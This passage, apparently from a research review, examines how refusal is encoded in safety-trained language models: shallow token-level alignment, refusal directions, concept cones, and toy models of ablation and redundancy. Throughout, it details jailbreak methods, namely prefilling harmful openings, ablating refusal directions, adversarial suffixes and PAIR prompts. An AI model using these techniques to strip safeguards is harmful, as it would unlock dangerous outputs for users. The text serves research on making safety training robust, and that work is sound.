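Safety training can also be narrow in that it changes only the beginning of the model's answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

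Much of a safety-trained model's refusal behavior depends on these opening words. The Llama base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made it start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 percent. Base models are trained on enough text to predict how a sentence like that continues, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making the opening more likely.

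To see whether it had done more than that, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the next-token probabilities of the base and chat models at each position. The two models differed most over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. In terms of probabilities,

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given first token)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by reducing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest given that token stays high, so a user who supplies the first token can get the rest. Llama-2 chat gave no harmful answers to the plain requests, but when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1 percent, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0 percent.

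Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to refuse after the first few tokens. Example refusals don't usually begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening for the training to correct. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. When attackers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, their success rate fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, and the model was only slightly less helpful on ordinary tasks. Harmful fine-tuning could still undo the new training, but the experiment shows that the shallowness came from the training data rather than from a limit of transformers.

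Later studies suggest that how far into a response safety training reaches depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response in three models. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a version that trains in stages. Newer models can still depend on being able to open with a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that instructing Llama-3.1-8B to answer with a single letter suppressed its refusals.

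Even when safety training has only a shallow effect on the output, the model can still represent the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's reply into the middle of harmful responses. The activations at those tokens clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and the distinction was clearer when the tokens were inserted further into the response.

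### Varying how refusals begin

If chat models learn to refuse with a few stock phrases, those phrases might explain why one direction controls refusal. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tested this idea on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with public versions from several stages of training. The base version rarely refused, and removing the difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. The first fine-tuned version already had a working refusal direction, and later versions kept nearly the same one.

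The argument starts at the last layer, where the model scores each token t in the vocabulary by multiplying the final activation with that token's own vector, w(t). Suppose a training example has a refusal that begins with token r. One training step would then push the final activation by an amount proportional to

w(r) − (average of w over all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities)

Training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in a similar direction if every refusal begins with "I", because w(r) is then the same for each request. The direction varies across requests if the refusals open with different words.

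Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank. For a set of activation changes, this is their total squared length divided by the largest amount of that total that lies along any single direction. Suppose training moves the activations of four harmful requests by 3 units each. The total squared length is 4 × 3² = 36. If all four move in the same direction, the stable rank is 36/36 = 1. If they move in four perpendicular directions, no direction accounts for more than 9, and the stable rank is 36/9 = 4.

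The difference in means is a good summary of the changes in the first case and a poor one in the second. Written in terms of the four directions, the changes in the second case are (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and so on, and their average points along r = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Removing r from the first change gives

(3, 0, 0, 0) − 1.5 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (2.25, −0.75, −0.75, −0.75)

which still has 87 percent of its original length. Ablating one direction would leave most of the refusal signal intact.

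In OLMo, the stable rank was close to the first case, at about 1 to 3. Labunets calculated it from the differences between the activations for 60 harmful prompts at a time and the average for harmless prompts. Labunets also applied one small step of refusal training for each prompt, which moved the activations, on average, towards the refusal direction. Training steps on random English words moved them away from it.

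To test whether the openings matter, Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer. In each run, the refusals in the training data began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. Labunets compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60 percent of the questions. With more openings, the stable rank was higher and ablation removed fewer refusals. In two runs that Labunets followed throughout training, ablation reduced the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points (22 of 40 questions) with 8 openings and 37.5 points (15 questions) with 16.

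This is the most direct evidence that the wording of refusals affects how easy they are to remove, but it comes from only seven questions in one small model. The chemistry questions were harmless and the model already had a refusal direction before this training, so the experiment may not reflect how a model first learns to refuse dangerous requests. Labunets also computed each direction from the prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker, but did not try removing several directions, which an attacker could do. Labunets concludes that varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence. Other researchers have tried training on longer refusals instead.

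Repetitive refusals are still easy to find in safety research. *NeuroBreak* (2025) retrains only the neurons it identifies as important for safety. It builds its training examples by adding the type of harm to common templates such as "I cannot provide guidance on". If Labunets is right, such data would tend to make refusal easier to ablate.

The wording of refusals also affects how they are measured. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed refusal-related components from Gemma-2-9B-IT and found that the model often avoided the question more softly instead. On one set of prompts, formal refusals fell from 65 to 40 percent of responses, while deflections, such as changing the subject, rose from 35 to 50 percent. A judge that recognises only formal refusals would report a drop of 25 percentage points, although only 10 percent of responses neither refused nor deflected after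 the edit.

### Whether a small weight change implies a low-dimensional signal

Safety training's change to a model's weights can be small because the weights moved only a short distance, because few of them moved, or because the change has low rank. Only low rank limits the number of directions involved, so a small change doesn't by itself show that the signal safety training adds is low-dimensional and therefore easy to ablate.

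If training adds 0.001 to every diagonal entry of a matrix, the output for each activation a changes by 0.001a. This change is small, but its direction varies with the activation. Adding a matrix that always outputs some multiple of u could change the weights much more, yet it would change the output only along u.

The finding that refusal depends on 3 percent of the weights also doesn't imply that it depends on a few directions, because changing a small share of the weights can affect many directions. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 4,096 diagonal entries, about 0.02 percent of the total, and changing only those can affect all 4,096 dimensions.

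A rank-one change to a matrix can only change its output along one direction. But Wei and colleagues removed up to 100 ranks from a matrix, which can change its output along as many as 100 directions. Changes to different matrices can also point in different directions, and later layers transform the results further. The permanent version of directional ablation is a special case because it makes a rank-one change to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, removing the same direction r each time.

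A small weight change and a single dominant direction can occur together. In the GPT-2 experiment by Lee and colleagues, tiny weight changes added up to a consistent shift in the activations. Jain and colleagues found both properties. But Labunets's results suggest that the dominant direction may come from repetitive training data, in which case either property could occur without the other.

The chemistry experiment doesn't settle this, because Labunets didn't measure how far the weights moved. The runs took different numbers of training steps to reach the same refusal rate, so the more varied refusals may also have required larger weight changes. A cleaner test would be to train models to the same refusal rate with weight changes of the same size, varying only the openings, and then compare the stable rank and the effect of ablation.

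Even a low stable rank wouldn't guarantee that ablation works. Stable rank describes how activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, and the largest difference may not be what causes the model to refuse. Labunets notes that a layer's stable rank doesn't measure how strongly its refusal direction affects the model's behaviour.

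## Whether refusal occupies one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues could turn refusal off and on in 13 models, using a single direction in each. Other researchers have since found several directions that work in the same model, and directions that differ with the reason for refusing. They have also found hints that refusal may be nonlinear.

If refusal occupies a single direction, removing it should end refusals of every kind. Refusal might instead occupy many directions, each of which controls it independently, but showing this requires evidence that the extra directions aren't just inexact versions of the first. It's also possible that one direction controls refusal and weaker ones influence that direction, in which case removing a weaker one should stop only some refusals. Finally, refusal might be encoded nonlinearly. This is the hardest account to support, because it requires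 that a model can still refuse after an edit has removed all the information encoded in linear directions.

### Three ways to count dimensions

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because researchers have been counting different things. Some count the dimensions that encode refusal, which are those along which the activations of refused requests differ from those of answered ones. Others count how many directions suffice to turn refusal on or off for some kind of request, or how many someone must remove to eliminate refusal altogether.

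A made-up model shows how the answers can differ. In its activations, component *a* rises with the danger of a request, *b* rises when the model can't do what the user asks, and *c* sets the tone of the refusal. The model refuses if *a* or *b* is above 1.

| Request | (a, b, c) | Unedited | a removed | a and b removed | 4 added to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb | (4, 0, 2) | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
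| Write a scam letter | (4, 0, −2) | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| What did you eat today? | (0, 4, 0) | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| A pasta recipe | (0, 0, 0) | Answers | Answers | Answers | Refuses |

The refused requests differ from the recipe in three dimensions. One direction, *a*, is enough to control refusal of dangerous requests, since removing *a* stops the model from refusing them and adding *a* makes it refuse. Removing all refusal requires removing two directions.

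No single direction can replace both a and b in this example. The natural candidate lies halfway between them, at r = (0.71, 0.71, 0), and removing it changes the bomb request from (4, 0, 2) to (2, −2, 2). The danger component is still above 1, so the model still refuses. But if the model refused only when the component along a or b was above 3, removing r would stop every refusal. The number of directions to remove therefore also depends on how strong the signal must be for the later layers to produce a refusal.

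### Searching for directions by gradient descent

Since the difference in means can easily miss a second direction, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, search for directions by their effects instead. They start with a random vector r and adjust it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that also trains neural networks, while leaving the model's own weights alone. Each step reduces a weighted sum of three errors:

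error = error(removal) + error(addition) + error(side effects)

The first is low if the model answers harmful requests when r is removed, and the second is low if the model refuses harmless requests when r is added. The third is low if removing r doesn't change the model's answers to harmless requests.

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the trained direction produced harmful answers about as often as removing the difference-in-means direction, and did less damage to the models' other behavior. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA before any edit, 52.8 without its difference-in-means direction and 56.7 without the trained one. Across seven models, removing the trained direction instead reduced this drop by 40 percent on average. So part of the drop in truthfulness that Arditi and colleagues noticed probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from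 a link between refusal and truthfulness.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of working directions. A concept cone is the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors and every direction in the set controls refusal, both by removal and by addition. If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is a quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), because a negative multiple would pull against refusal.

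Wollschläger and colleagues trained cones of increasing dimension and tested 256 random directions from each. Every model they tried had cones of up to five dimensions, but there was no clear cutoff, because more of the sampled directions worked badly as the dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit levelled off at four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest that longer activation vectors (5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model against 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one) leave room for more perpendicular directions.

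By definition, removing any one direction in a refusal cone suppresses refusal. A five-dimensional cone therefore gives an attacker more directions to choose from, and the attacker still needs to remove only one.

A cone also doesn't imply that the model makes several separate decisions. Take the earlier hypothetical model that refuses when a + b exceeds 3.5, and a harmful request at (3, 3). Removing a or b alone stops the refusal, and so does removing a direction between them, such as r = (0.6, 0.8):

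h′ = (3, 3) − 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, −0.36)

The sum is now 0.12. Every direction between a and b works, so this model has a two-dimensional concept cone, even though its decision depends on only one number. A cone can arise simply because many directions overlap with the one that determines the decision.

There is some evidence that different directions within a cone succeed on somewhat different prompts. For each harmful prompt, Wollschläger and colleagues drew a few directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. This gave a higher attack success rate than sampling the same number of answers with a single direction removed, though the advantage faded as the number of draws grew.

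### Why perpendicular directions can interact

If r and v are perpendicular, removing v leaves the component along r untouched:

r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x

That holds only at the moment of the edit. The next layer computes its update from the edited activation, and that update may depend on the component the edit removed. Suppose an activation has 3 units along r and 3 along v, and the next layer adds half of the r component to the v component. Without the edit, the v component rises to 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. If the edit removes r first, the layer adds nothing and the v component stays at 3, a third lower than it would have been, even though r and v are at right angles.

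Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. So they define a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

The cosine is the component of the activation along a direction, divided by the activation's length. "x without μ" is the activation the model computes when the edit removes μ at that layer and at all earlier ones, so the condition also covers indirect effects. In practice, the search penalises departures from the two equations, so the directions it finds are only approximately independent.

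With this penalty, the search still found several refusal directions independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each was less effective than the one before, though all worked much better than random vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues then removed several of these directions at once from Gemma 2 2B. Attack success rose as more directions were removed, exceeded the rate for the difference in means at four directions, and rose little after that. Removing difference-in-means vectors from several layers together did not produce a similar improvement.

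Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The steady gains suggest that the directions are not copies of one another, but the a + b model would produce the same gains. In that model, a strong request at (5, 5) still triggers a refusal after a is removed, because b alone exceeds 3.5, but not after both are removed. The evidence therefore fits one decision with several inputs as well as it fits several decisions. The search may also have been too narrow to distinguish these possibilities, as Wollschläger and colleagues partly acknowledge, because it trained every direction towards the same target answers, which came from adding or removing the difference in means.

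Gradient descent might also find directions that no ordinary text ever activates. To check, the researchers trained adversarial suffixes to reduce the activation along one of the independent directions. The suffixes did reduce it, so text can affect at least this direction. They also jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time, about as often as removing the direction did.

### One dominant direction with smaller ones around it

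Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, study what safety training adds to a model. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is already a chat model, and trained it further to refuse requests disguised by known jailbreaks. On a 0-to-1 scale, the average harmfulness of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted the matrix W and vector b that best predict the new activations from the old:

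x(after) ≈ W x(before) + b

Subtracting the identity matrix from W leaves the change, which a standard decomposition splits into perpendicular directions ordered by size. Pan and colleagues define the effective rank as the number of these directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total squared size. Any such count depends on the share the researcher chooses. If the squared sizes are 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the effective rank is 1 for a 90 percent share, 3 for 95 percent and 4 for 99 percent.

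With supervised training on refusals, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every share tested. It peaked around the twentieth layer, where the model used more directions, and returned to 1 at the last layer. With preference optimisation, the rank kept rising to the last layer, perhaps because that training data contained more varied answers.

The largest direction predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it from a later layer eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse. Smaller directions had narrower roles. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and worked against refusal. Another responded when a fictional scenario came with an instruction to begin "Sure, I'm happy to help", a pattern typical of the PAIR jailbreak method. When Pan and colleagues removed this direction, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused other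 attacks.

In this experiment, several dimensions encode what the model learned about refusal, and removing one of them eliminates refusal. However, most of the analysis concerns one model, whose training data came from a handful of jailbreak methods. A direction specific to PAIR may exist only because the data included PAIR prompts. Pan and colleagues expect the effective rank to grow with more varied data and larger models.

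They also suppressed most of the smaller directions at once and left the largest alone, which reduced refusal. They read this as evidence that the smaller directions support the largest. But the edit moved the activations of harmful requests along the largest direction away from those of harmless requests. If the model now mistook harmful requests for harmless ones, one would expect the activations to move closer together. The edit may just have disrupted the later layers.

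### The case for a nonlinear geometry

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that refusal is nonlinear. They gave harmful and harmless prompts to six small models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families and compressed the activations into a few dimensions using three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions of greatest variation. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together, so they can stretch the gaps between groups.

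They scored how well the two kinds of prompt separated, from 0 for complete overlap to about −1 for very strong separation. Each model's best score fell between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, between −0.60 and −0.73 with t-SNE, and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP.

The nonlinear methods separate the two groups of prompts better in every model, but this is weak evidence about refusal. Methods that stretch gaps will improve the score even when a plane already divides the groups perfectly. PCA can also miss a direction that divides them perfectly if the activations vary more in other directions. The linear classifiers that Wei and colleagues trained on single attention heads separated the two kinds of request, so a nonlinear method isn't needed to distinguish them.

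The comparison is also between harmful and harmless prompts, not between refused and answered ones. In the smallest Qwen model, PCA separated the groups best after the first attention step, when the model had hardly begun to process the request. At that point the groups probably differ mainly in wording.

Refusal may be represented nonlinearly, but plots can't establish this. An edit would provide better evidence. If researchers removed all the linear information about refusal and the model still refused as before, something nonlinear would have to be responsible. The more thorough linear erasure that Marshall and colleagues tried came closest to this test, but a flawed estimate of the direction could also explain its disappointing results.

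### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, for instance when they can't see an attached picture or the question makes no sense. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether such refusals share a direction with safety refusals. Their eleven categories, drawn from four benchmarks, included hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. They computed a difference in means for each category in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model.

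In Gemma, the directions for two different categories typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions from different samples of the same category usually had a cosine of at least 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. Some of the difference may come from the subjects of the prompts, since a direction computed from requests for hate speech will partly track the topic of hate speech as well as refusal.

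The directions had much more similar effects when Joad and colleagues added them. In Gemma, adding any of the eleven raised the refusal rate to 92–100 percent on prompts the model should refuse and 93–100 percent on benign ones. When a model refuses nearly everything, refusal rates can't differ much between directions. At lower strengths, Joad and colleagues still report much the same trade-off between correct and unnecessary refusals across directions, though those from the non-safety categories took effect more gradually.

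Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Adding 10 units of one also moves the activation 5 units along the other, and adding 20 units moves it 10, so a researcher can make up for poor alignment between the directions by adding more. Removal can't be scaled up this way, because removing one direction entirely from a signal that lies along the other still leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or 87 percent, of the signal's length. Experiments that add directions will therefore tend to make refusal look simpler than experiments that remove them.

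The directions differed most in the reason the model gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete questions claimed not to understand. Steered along the direction for questions that treat the model as human, it explained that it was an AI. In Gemma, this second direction made every refusal in the test cite the model's limitations, while a safety direction made every refusal cite harm. The effect was weaker in Llama, where refusals produced by the treat-as-human direction most often cited safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes a similar split for one matched pair of prompts. Directions for "I don't know" and "I shouldn't" both generally increased refusal, but the first shifted the stated reason towards lack of knowledge and the second shifted it towards safety.

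Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, to look for an explanation. They found a small core of features that were active across the refusal categories, and a longer tail of features tied to particular subjects or styles. If every direction contains some of the core features, adding any one of the directions will cause refusals, while the tail features affect the wording.

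Ablating the direction derived from safety prompts nearly ended safety-style refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the time in the non-safety categories. Joad and colleagues then computed one direction from prompts pooled across all eleven categories, and ablating it stopped 87 percent of the refusals in Qwen, 70 percent in Llama and 81 percent in Gemma. Because the pooled direction is a single direction, this result supports a large component shared across categories at least as much as it supports a multidimensional account.

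The reported figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile. In a test on the mixed prompts, removing it stopped only 2 to 14 percent of refusals. That share should be far higher if removing the direction nearly ended safety-style refusals and these made up much of the mix. The pooled direction does better in both sets of results, but how much better is uncertain.

Mistaken refusals may occupy more directions than justified ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that explaining 80 percent of the variance in activations takes substantially more principal components for wrongly refused prompts than for harmful refused prompts. This count overstates how many dimensions encode refusal, because variance includes everything that differs between prompts. It also doesn't measure how many of those components affect whether the model refuses.

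### Refusing because of an instruction

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues count the directions needed to control a behaviour. They call a behaviour t-dimensionally steerable if using more directions strengthens control up to t directions but makes little difference beyond that. Control must strengthen both when adding directions to cause the behaviour and when removing them to suppress it. Only coherent answers count as successes, so an edit can't score well by making the model incoherent.

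Wang and colleagues tested sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction nearly reached the maximum in both models, though it wasn't always the same direction. All three of their methods for deriving directions worked in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama. Their PCA method subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before it looks for directions, so it may discard what the difference in means captures.

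They also studied refusals unrelated to safety by instructing the models to refuse every request, including questions about nuclear fission. Removing the safety directions did little to stop these refusals. They then derived new directions by comparing refusals of harmless questions with helpful answers to the same questions. Removing as many as five of these directions left Llama still refusing and made Qwen incoherent.

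Wang and colleagues infer that refusal in general has a richer geometry than safety refusal, but there are other possible explanations. They measured the new directions at the end of finished responses, where an activation may reflect that the model has just refused, not that it is about to. A model that declines a question about fission because of an instruction may also be using its general ability to follow instructions, which no refusal direction would capture. And although the five directions they tried were not enough, a single better-chosen direction might be.

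Llama-2's long default system prompt prevented most harmful answers after ablation. Wang and colleagues tried a one-sentence instruction to decline harmful requests, but removing one direction still suppressed refusal. The instruction to refuse everything was much harder to overcome, possibly because a model can obey it without judging whether a request is harmful, a judgement that may have its own representation. This is a guess, since the two studies used different models, prompts and measures.

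### How many directions an attacker has to remove

Someone who wants harmful answers needs to remove only a few directions, because refusals of incomplete questions don't matter to them. Removing one direction ended nearly all refusals of harmful requests in the four models that Lee, Lee and colleagues tested. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions, but each works on its own, so removing one is still enough.

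Refusal could occupy more directions in models with different training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that the difference in means captured refusal well under some training methods and poorly under others. In a Gemma model trained with ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, edits along this direction triggered a "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled part. In a Llama model, the edits made accuracy on MMLU collapse, so the direction was involved in more than refusal.

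Whether refusal survives ablation depends more on how the directions combine than on how many there are. In the model that refuses when a + b is above 3.5, an ordinary harmful request is refused only if both components are present, so removing either one ends the refusal. In the model that refuses when either a or b is above 1, a request that raised both components to 4 would still be refused after one was removed, because the other is a backup. A developer who wanted refusal to survive ablation would need backups of this kind, strong enough that removing a single direction between them could not bring both below the threshold. None of these studies searched for the smallest set of directions whose removal ends every kind of refusal and leaves the model coherent, so the third count is still unknown.

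## How the account predicts failure, and what a fair test needs

If a model refuses because one component of its activations is large, we can predict which safety interventions will fail when that component is ablated. Training that only strengthens the component should fail. Training that gives the model a separate signal to refuse should hold up better, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model should prevent harm even when it stops refusing.

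### A toy model with a threshold of 2

Suppose a model adds up its signals that a request is harmful and refuses if the total exceeds 2. Three versions of this model, A, B and C, receive the same request for help with a weapon.

Model A has one signal with a strength of 4, so it refuses. Ablating the signal reduces the score to 0, and A gives a harmful answer. Model B has the same signal plus a second one with a strength of 3, for a total score of 7. If only the first signal is ablated, the score is 3 and B still refuses, but if both are ablated, it stops refusing. Model C has the same single signal as A but never learned anything about weapons, so after ablation it stops refusing but gives a useless answer.

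| Model | Unedited | First signal removed | Both signals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one signal | 4, refuses | 0, harmful answer | No second signal |
| B: two signals | 7, refuses | 3, refuses | 0, harmful answer |
| C: one signal, no knowledge | 4, refuses | 0, useless answer | No second signal |

Model A's only safety intervention is refusal training. Ablating the refusal direction should bring its refusal rate close to zero and raise the attack success rate as far as the model's knowledge allows. This prediction matches what *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* claims about existing chat models. If Model A kept refusing after a well-run ablation, the single-direction account would be wrong for that model.

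Model B illustrates the prediction for redundant signals. In practice, a model with a backup signal would probably lose some refusals, because requests differ in strength. A milder request might give B signals of 2 and 1.5. The total of 3.5 triggers a refusal, but ablating the first signal leaves 1.5, and B answers. Even when B still refuses after ablation, its score is closer to the threshold. On the stronger request, a jailbreak that lowers the score by 2 fails on the intact model (7 − 2 = 5) but works on the ablated one (3 − 2 = 1). A tester who tries the two attacks separately would miss that they work in combination.

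Model C shows what the account predicts for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. Its refusal rate falls exactly as A's does, so measuring refusal alone doesn't distinguish the two. Its attack success rate stays low, and no ablation can raise it, though someone could still supply the missing material by fine-tuning or in the prompt. Real interventions can mix these cases. Safety pretraining, for example, both filters dangerous text and adds refusals, so it might produce a model that resembles C on some subjects and A on others.

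### When a second signal works as a backup

Model B survives in the table because the edit removes only its first signal. A tester using the difference in means would probably not isolate that signal. If harmful requests give B signals of (4, 3) and harmless ones give (0, 0), the difference in means is (4, 3), which has length 5 and points along r = (0.8, 0.6). Ablating r removes both signals at once:

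(4, 3) − 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0, 0)

Signals that vary between requests don't help if B only adds them. Suppose one harmful request gives (6, 1) and another gives (1, 6). Their average is (3.5, 3.5), and removing that direction from both leaves (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5). Each pair sums to 0, so B answers both requests.

Now suppose B counts a negative signal as zero instead of letting it cancel a positive one. Each request still scores 2.5 after the edit, and B refuses both. Real networks can behave this way because their MLPs reduce negative values to nearly zero.

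If a model has redundant signals, refusal should therefore survive the loss of one direction when the signals differ enough between requests and later layers can respond to each signal by itself. This may be why ablation removed fewer refusals from the models that Labunets trained on more varied openings. Finding several working directions, as in a concept cone, doesn't show that a model meets either condition.

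### A badly estimated direction

When a model keeps refusing after ablation, either the safety intervention worked or the test was too weak. A poor estimate of the refusal direction is perhaps the simplest way for a test to be too weak. If the tester's direction has a cosine of c with the true one, removing it from a signal of strength s leaves

s × (1 − c²)

along the true direction. For Model A, with s = 4, the remainder exceeds 2 whenever c is below about 0.71. A direction with a cosine of 0.6 leaves 2.56, so A still refuses even though it has no backup.

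Estimating the direction from too few prompts can cause such an error. Suppose the true average activations for harmful and harmless prompts are 3 units apart, and individual activations typically lie 15 units from the average for their set. With n prompts in each set, the sampling error in the difference is about 15 × √(2/n) units long, and in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the true difference.

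| Prompts in each set | Length of error | Cosine with true direction | Model A's score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 0.41 | 3.3, refuses |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.82 | 1.3, answers |

The first test would report that A's safety training survived. The second, on the same model, would report that it failed.

Safety training may also rotate the direction, in which case a tester who reuses the one measured before training will remove the wrong direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured the direction in a Mistral model before and after fine-tuning that included examples of refusals. The two directions had a cosine of 0.72. In the toy model, that would leave a score of 1.9, barely below the threshold.

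### Normalisation layers

A transformer layer usually rescales an activation to a standard size (normalisation) before using it, so removing one component enlarges the others. If Model B's activation is (4, 3), its length is 5 and the second signal is 0.6 of that length. After the edit, the activation is (0, 3) and the second signal is the whole length, so the next layer receives a stronger second signal than it did before.

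Some models also normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, multiplying every entry by its own learned factor. This can undo part of a permanent weight edit. Suppose an edited matrix outputs (0.8, −0.6, 2), which has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the normalisation halves the second entry, the output becomes (0.8, −0.3, 2), and

r · (0.8, −0.3, 2) = 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24

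so some of the removed direction is back in the stream. The weight edit and the activation edit are equivalent only if the matrix's output enters the stream unchanged. When a weight edit fails on a model with this design, the failure may reflect the architecture and have nothing to do with the safety training.

### Later layers that compensate

A network can also repair some of the damage as it runs. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's attention output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the token the model had originally ranked first.

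McGrath and colleagues found that after the edit, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the top-ranked token lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so training with missing parts can't explain the effect.

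If the same happened to Model A, ablating its signal at one layer would take the score from 4 to 0, later layers would bring it back to 2.8, and A would refuse. But the experiment tested facts rather than refusals, and it removed whole attention outputs instead of single directions. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether networks also compensate for missing features. The closest evidence on refusal comes from *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, where edits along the refusal direction seemed to trigger similar compensation in the Gemma model.

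A model that repairs itself after an edit still refuses, so its safety training has survived that edit. This doesn't show that refusal never depended on the direction r, or that a more thorough edit would also fail. For example, ablating r at every layer prevents later layers from restoring the component along r, although they could still compensate along another direction.

Editing only one layer may explain why Gemma 2 9B looked almost immune to removal of the difference-in-means direction in *Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The model's refusals of 100 harmful requests fell only from 96 to 92. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed the direction throughout the network in a version of the same model that had undergone fine-tuning designed to keep its behaviour unchanged, and 59 percent of the refusals disappeared. The studies used different prompts and judges, so the comparison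 is rough.

### Weak judges and lucky runs

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a keyword judge against an independent one on 160 answers from a model whose activations the researchers had edited with varying strength. The keyword judge recognised 46 of the 80 refusals and wrongly flagged one of the other 80 answers. It missed refusals without a stock phrase, such as an objection that a request "perpetuates a harmful stereotype". On answers produced under the strongest edits, the two judges agreed only half the time, the same rate as if the keyword judge had never reported a refusal.

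This error makes ablation look too successful, because the judge misses refusals that survived. Other errors make the safety training look more robust than it is. A judge may mistake an apology followed by help for a refusal, or a careless reader may credit the safety training for harmless gibberish. Whether a judge overcounts or undercounts refusals therefore matters as much as its overall accuracy, and researchers can estimate this bias by reading a sample of the edited model's answers themselves.

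Test results also depend on chance, because different prompts produce a different estimate of the direction, and repeating the safety training with a different random seed produces a different model. Suppose an attack defeats a defence in one run out of five. An attacker can keep trying until a run works, but a tester who runs the attack once will report survival 80 percent of the time. Even five runs without a failure would not prove much, since a defence that fails 45 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance (0.55⁵) of surviving all five.

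### Controls for a fair test

Each of these errors has a control that would reveal it or at least make it less likely.

| Control | Error it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Run the same ablation on an ordinary refusal-trained model | The edit is too weak to work on any model |
| Ablate a random direction, and an unrelated one with a large component | Refusal disappears because the edit disrupts the whole network |
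| Estimate the direction again on the trained model | The tester removes an outdated direction |
| Remove more than one direction | A backup signal or later compensation hides how easily refusal fails |
| Repeat the training and the ablation | One run was lucky |
| Score harm as well as refusal | Model C looks like Model A |
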